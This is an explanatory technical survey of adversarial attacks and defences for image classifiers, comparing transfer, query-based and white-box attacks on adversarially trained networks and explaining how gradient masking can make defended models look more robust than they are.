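The attack approximates the inner maximum, which is the loss under the worst change δ within the bound ε, given the current weights θ. Training then lowers the average worst-case loss. Researchers call the resulting model robust, but its training covers only changes within that bound. It also usually gets more unaltered pictures wrong than an ordinarily trained model does. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures with a version of the method that needs less computation. Their robust ResNet-152 labelled 61% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 73% for the ordinary one. Their simple training recipe may explain part of the drop.

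### What a failed attack proves

If an attack succeeds on 4% of pictures, at least 4% have an adversarial example within the bound. The true share could be as high as 100%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other pictures.

In the linear formula for transfer, an attacker using a surrogate needs a bound 1/(2a − 1) times as large as a white-box attacker does, where a measures how well the signs of the two gradients agree. Adversarial training makes the model harder for anyone to attack, because it raises the bound that even a white-box attacker needs. A badly matched surrogate lowers a, which hinders only the attacker who uses it. Suppose the allowed bound is 4/255, a is 0.55, and a white-box attacker needs between 1/255 and 3/255 for every picture. An attacker using the surrogate needs ten times as much and fails on every picture, while a white-box attack succeeds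 on all of them.

### Thirteen attacks on a robust network

*RobustBlack* measured this gap in practice. Its first experiment tested nine transfer attacks and four query-based attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The attacks were untargeted and used 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with a bound of 4/255 (about 0.016), less than a third of the 0.05 common in earlier tests. All the surrogates were ordinary networks.

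The best surrogate-based attacks usually succeeded on the ordinary ResNet-50 but rarely on the robust one. LGV, which attacks several further-trained copies of one surrogate, succeeded on 90% of pictures with the ordinary model and 1.3% with the robust one. The rates were 90% and 3.6% for TREMBA, which searches among patterns from a trained generator, and 81% and 2.8% for BASES, which adjusts the weights of an ensemble.

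Some of these figures are uncertain. LGV's success rate on the ordinary network is below 40% in the first version of the paper, from December 2024, but 90% in a later version. On the robust network, its rate is 1.3% in one table and 2.9% in another, probably because the surrogates differed. Another transfer attack, Admix, has success rates of 77.9% and 99.95% for what seems to be the same test. The higher figure must be a mistake, since the rate is only 98.3% at four times the bound. The main result still holds, because every surrogate-based attack stayed below 4% on the robust network.

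More computation hardly helped. Four times as many search steps raised TREMBA's success rate from 3.6% to 5.2% and slightly lowered that of BASES, to 2.6%. Allowing larger changes, up to 16/255, helped more, and TREMBA then succeeded on 33% of pictures and BASES on 14%.

### How much the black-box attacks missed

For a white-box comparison, *RobustBlack* used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each model. The four are two automated versions of PGD with different losses, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, the only one that works from scores alone (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack because a model's measured robustness can vary greatly with the type of attack (*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, 2025).

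*RobustBlack* took nine robust models from this ranking. The table gives attack success rates in percent on four of them at 4/255. The two ResNets had basic adversarial training, while the other two also had heavy data augmentation, pretraining and other refinements. SignFlip is a label-only attack that randomly flips the signs of some of the changes.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-L |
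|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| BASES | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| TREMBA | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SignFlip | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Square Attack | 20.6 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| AutoAttack | 50.5 | 43.8 | 28.0 | 26.0 |

AutoAttack changed the robust ResNet-50's label on nearly half of the pictures, while TREMBA changed it on about one in 28. On Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded 21 times as often as TREMBA. A defender who tested only with TREMBA would therefore greatly underestimate how many pictures are vulnerable. Square Attack gives a much better lower bound on that number, but AutoAttack still succeeded on 2.5 to 3.1 times as many pictures as Square Attack did.

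Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries per picture here, and a higher limit would probably have narrowed the gap. But a stronger white-box attack might find adversarial examples that all four parts of AutoAttack miss, so the true ratio could also be larger than three.

The success rates appear to count only pictures that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Swin-L was 59.6% accurate under AutoAttack, which fits a success rate of 26% if it had already mislabelled about a fifth of the pictures. Its total error rate under attack, including the pictures it mislabelled beforehand, is therefore about 40%.

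A low success rate also doesn't protect a service from an attacker with many pictures. At 8.7% success and a limit of 1,000 queries per attack, the failed attacks on Swin-L add about 10,500 queries to each success. That is a lot compared with attacks on ordinary networks, but less than half the mean of 24,780 queries that NES needed for a targeted attack on Inception-v3.

Square Attack probably did better than the other attacks because it doesn't rely on an ordinary surrogate. Refined adversarial training may defeat it simply by moving the model's boundaries farther from the pictures, which would also explain why AutoAttack does worse. *RobustBlack* suggests instead that the training makes the boundaries different from the surrogate's, but that can't be right for an attack that has no surrogate.

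### When black-box and white-box rankings disagree

Models that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted black-box attacks better too. Black-box tests can therefore give a rough ranking of models by robustness, even when their success rates greatly understate how vulnerable the models are.

One of the nine models, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one to recover accuracy on unaltered pictures, didn't fit this pattern. AutoAttack succeeded on 25.5% of its pictures, the lowest rate for any of the nine, but BASES succeeded on 4.8%, compared with 1.3% for Swin-L. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the ordinary component, which resembles the attacker's surrogates. A black-box test would therefore have placed this model among the weaker ones. Both rankings have some validity, since an attacker without the weights may well use ordinary surrogates.

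Larger networks also tended to resist AutoAttack better, but they were not consistently better at resisting transfer attacks. AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.5% on the basic ResNet-18 to 42.9% on a wide ResNet-50, while the success rate of a simple momentum-based transfer attack rose slightly, from 1.28% to 1.34%.

### Robust surrogates for robust models

An attacker can also download a robust network and use it as a surrogate. *RobustBlack* tested this with a robust wide ResNet-101 and added a robust Swin-B for the ensemble attacks. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in percent with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly changes the surrogate's skip connections at each step.

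| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.6 → 16.0 | 1.0 → 12.4 | 0.5 → 8.9 |
| GHOST | 49.4 → 18.0 | 1.1 → 14.2 | 0.5 → 8.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 → 81.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 1.6 |
| BASES | 81.1 → 17.9 | 2.4 → 12.0 | 1.3 → 12.6 |
| TREMBA | 89.6 → 67.5 | 4.1 → 10.6 | 1.3 → 4.4 |

Changing the surrogates made BASES ten times as successful against Swin-L. It then beat Square Attack and came within a factor of about two of AutoAttack. Even the simple momentum attack, which makes no queries while searching, did slightly better than Square Attack with 1,000 queries. A poor choice of surrogate therefore caused most of the low success rates measured with ordinary surrogates on this model.

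The BASES result may somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do, because Swin-B is a smaller version of Swin-L and the same research group trained both by the same method. But both models were public, and attackers could have a similar advantage against a company that builds its classifier from a public robust network.

Gradient measurements support this explanation. On average, robust models' gradients had higher cosine similarity with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. In the linear formula, this corresponds to a higher value of a.

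LGV hardly benefited because its extra training at a high learning rate destroys the surrogate's robustness. AutoAttack fooled LGV's modified copies on every picture, while GHOST's copies of the same network kept an average accuracy of 51.5%. This also explains why LGV, unlike GHOST, still worked well against the ordinary ResNet-50 when it started from a robust surrogate.

Tests that leave out robust models can't show any of this. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, criticizes earlier evaluations for ignoring robust models and how the choice of surrogates affects the results.

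### Do robust surrogates help against ordinary models?

*RobustBlack* found that robust surrogates are much worse for attacking ordinary models, but Awad and colleagues found that they are better. Awad's group made adversarial examples on ordinary and robust versions of four small networks and tested them on eight larger architectures, also in both versions. Their attack adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The table gives the target models' accuracy on the adversarial examples, so lower figures mean better transfer.

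| Pictures tested | Ordinary models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered using ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered using robust surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

In both papers, robust surrogates work much better against robust models. The results for ordinary models differ, probably because of the perturbation bounds. Awad and colleagues trained their robust surrogates with changes of at most 2/255, then attacked with changes of up to 16/255. A direct PGD attack at just 5/255 reduced the robust DenseNet-121's accuracy from 63.5% to 8.1%, so at 16/255 the attacker could easily fool the surrogate and then continue to strengthen the example.

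*RobustBlack* used surrogates from near the top of RobustBench and limited changes to 4/255. A change that small may not fool the surrogate. It could easily have fooled the ordinary ResNet-50, but the attacker used patterns designed for a network that resists changes of that size.

The LGV result fits this explanation, since the surrogate regained most of its ability to fool the ordinary network once its robustness was removed. *RobustBlack* says it did not explore mild robustness. But neither paper varied the training bound and the attack bound separately, so the explanation still needs a direct test. For now, an attacker facing an ordinary model should consider a mildly robust surrogate if large changes are acceptable, and an ordinary one if the changes must be small.

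Robust surrogates also had no advantage for some closely related networks. An ordinary DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy against an attack made on an ordinary DenseNet-121, and 12.0% against one made on a robust surrogate. EfficientNet-B7 kept 14.4% against an attack made on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0, and 22.9% against one made on a robust surrogate.

Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on features that many models share, such as an ostrich's head and legs, whereas ordinary networks rely more on textures such as its feathers. Their pictures of influential pixels illustrate this but don't test it. They also warn that if adversarial training becomes widespread, attackers could use one robust model to fool others. The 13.2% makes that danger look larger than it is, because the attack used perturbations far larger than these models were trained to resist. Direct PGD at 5/255,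 less than a third of the size, left the same eight robust models with an average accuracy of only about 10%.

### Gradient masking

White-box tests can make a vulnerable model look safe. In *gradient masking*, a model's gradients are too small, unstable or misleading to guide an attack, even though adversarial examples exist close to the original images. PGD then fails, but an attacker can often find those examples by using a substitute model or comparing the model's scores at points farther apart.

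This can happen with defensive distillation, an early defence. The defender trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network, dividing the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. After training, the defender removes the division, so with T = 10, a lead of 5 for the correct class's logit becomes 50. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class. At a lead of 50, p differs from 1 by about 10^−22, so single-precision arithmetic rounds p to 1 and the slope becomes zero. FGSM then has no gradient to follow, although the decision boundary may be no farther from the input.

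Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on handwritten digits in 2016. FGSM mostly failed when they computed gradients on the distilled network. When they trained a substitute on that network's labels and attacked the substitute, the adversarial examples transferred to the distilled network at all three distillation temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100). The substitute had learned similar decision boundaries but still had usable gradients because it had not been distilled.

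They also tested adversarial training with single-step FGSM examples. The table shows how often FGSM fooled the defended digit network.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Gradient from the network itself | Gradient from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first row, the attacker without the weights succeeded almost four times as often as the attacker with them. A white-box attacker can also train a substitute, so having the weights can't be a disadvantage, and the white-box test must have missed many adversarial examples. It probably missed them because the loss of a network trained only on single-step examples can curve close to each picture, so that one step along the network's own gradient goes in the wrong direction. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step,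 so it might have found more of the missed examples.

Training with a larger ε gave real protection against changes of the same size. With ε at 0.3 in both training and attack, neither method fooled the network more than 1.3% of the time. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes is more promising than removing the gradient close to each picture. They also tried to approximate adversarial training on Google's service, where they could add adversarial examples only occasionally. The resulting classifier mislabelled every adversarial example made on a substitute, as well as 8.75% of ordinary digits.

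### A recent case

The same pattern appears in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), which trained image classifiers by trial and error instead of with the usual cross-entropy loss. For each picture, the network samples a label from its own probabilities or, half the time, completely at random. Training makes that label more likely if it is correct. The table gives the accuracy of two small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture.

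| Test | Usual training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD on the network itself | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD examples from the usual network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Full AutoAttack, including Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The transferred examples show that the new training method, which lowers ordinary accuracy by only about two points, provides almost none of the strong protection that PGD alone suggests. Zou and colleagues similarly conclude that the method makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients but doesn't remove them. During PGD, successive gradients on the new network had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 on the usual one, so the steps partly undid each other. The gradients were also about a sixth as large.

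The size of the allowed change should already have raised suspicion. PGD could change an image by up to 7 in L2 distance, while ZOO fooled CIFAR-10 networks with average changes of 0.2 to 0.4. A working white-box attack that can make such large changes should succeed on nearly every image.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training produced some real robustness. The combined network kept 32.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. But direct PGD still overestimated its robustness, leaving it with 48.6% accuracy, while examples transferred from a conventionally trained network that had also gone through adversarial training reduced it to 22.6%.

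### A check that works in one direction

Black-box attacks are a useful check on a white-box evaluation. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box one at the same bound, the white-box attack has failed to exploit its access to the model, and the defender should not trust its result. A defender can run this test with little computation by generating adversarial examples on an undefended copy of the network and submitting them to the defended one.

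A white-box attack that succeeds more often than a black-box one doesn't rule out gradient masking. In the last row of Papernot and colleagues' table, the white-box attack succeeded 29.6% of the time and the substitute attack 10.3%, but both could still have missed many adversarial examples. The comparison also depends on which black-box attack is used. A substitute trained on labels alone can get around distillation, but a score-based attack may receive only probabilities rounded to 0 and 1.

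AutoAttack does part of this check automatically because it includes Square Attack. The AutoAttack columns in Zou and colleagues' results appear to show the accuracy left after each successive attack, since two different attacks have identical figures for all four networks. If so, Square Attack fooled the combined network on another 3% of pictures after the three gradient-based attacks had failed on them. AutoAttack doesn't include transferred examples, so a defender has to test those separately, using both ordinary and robust surrogates.
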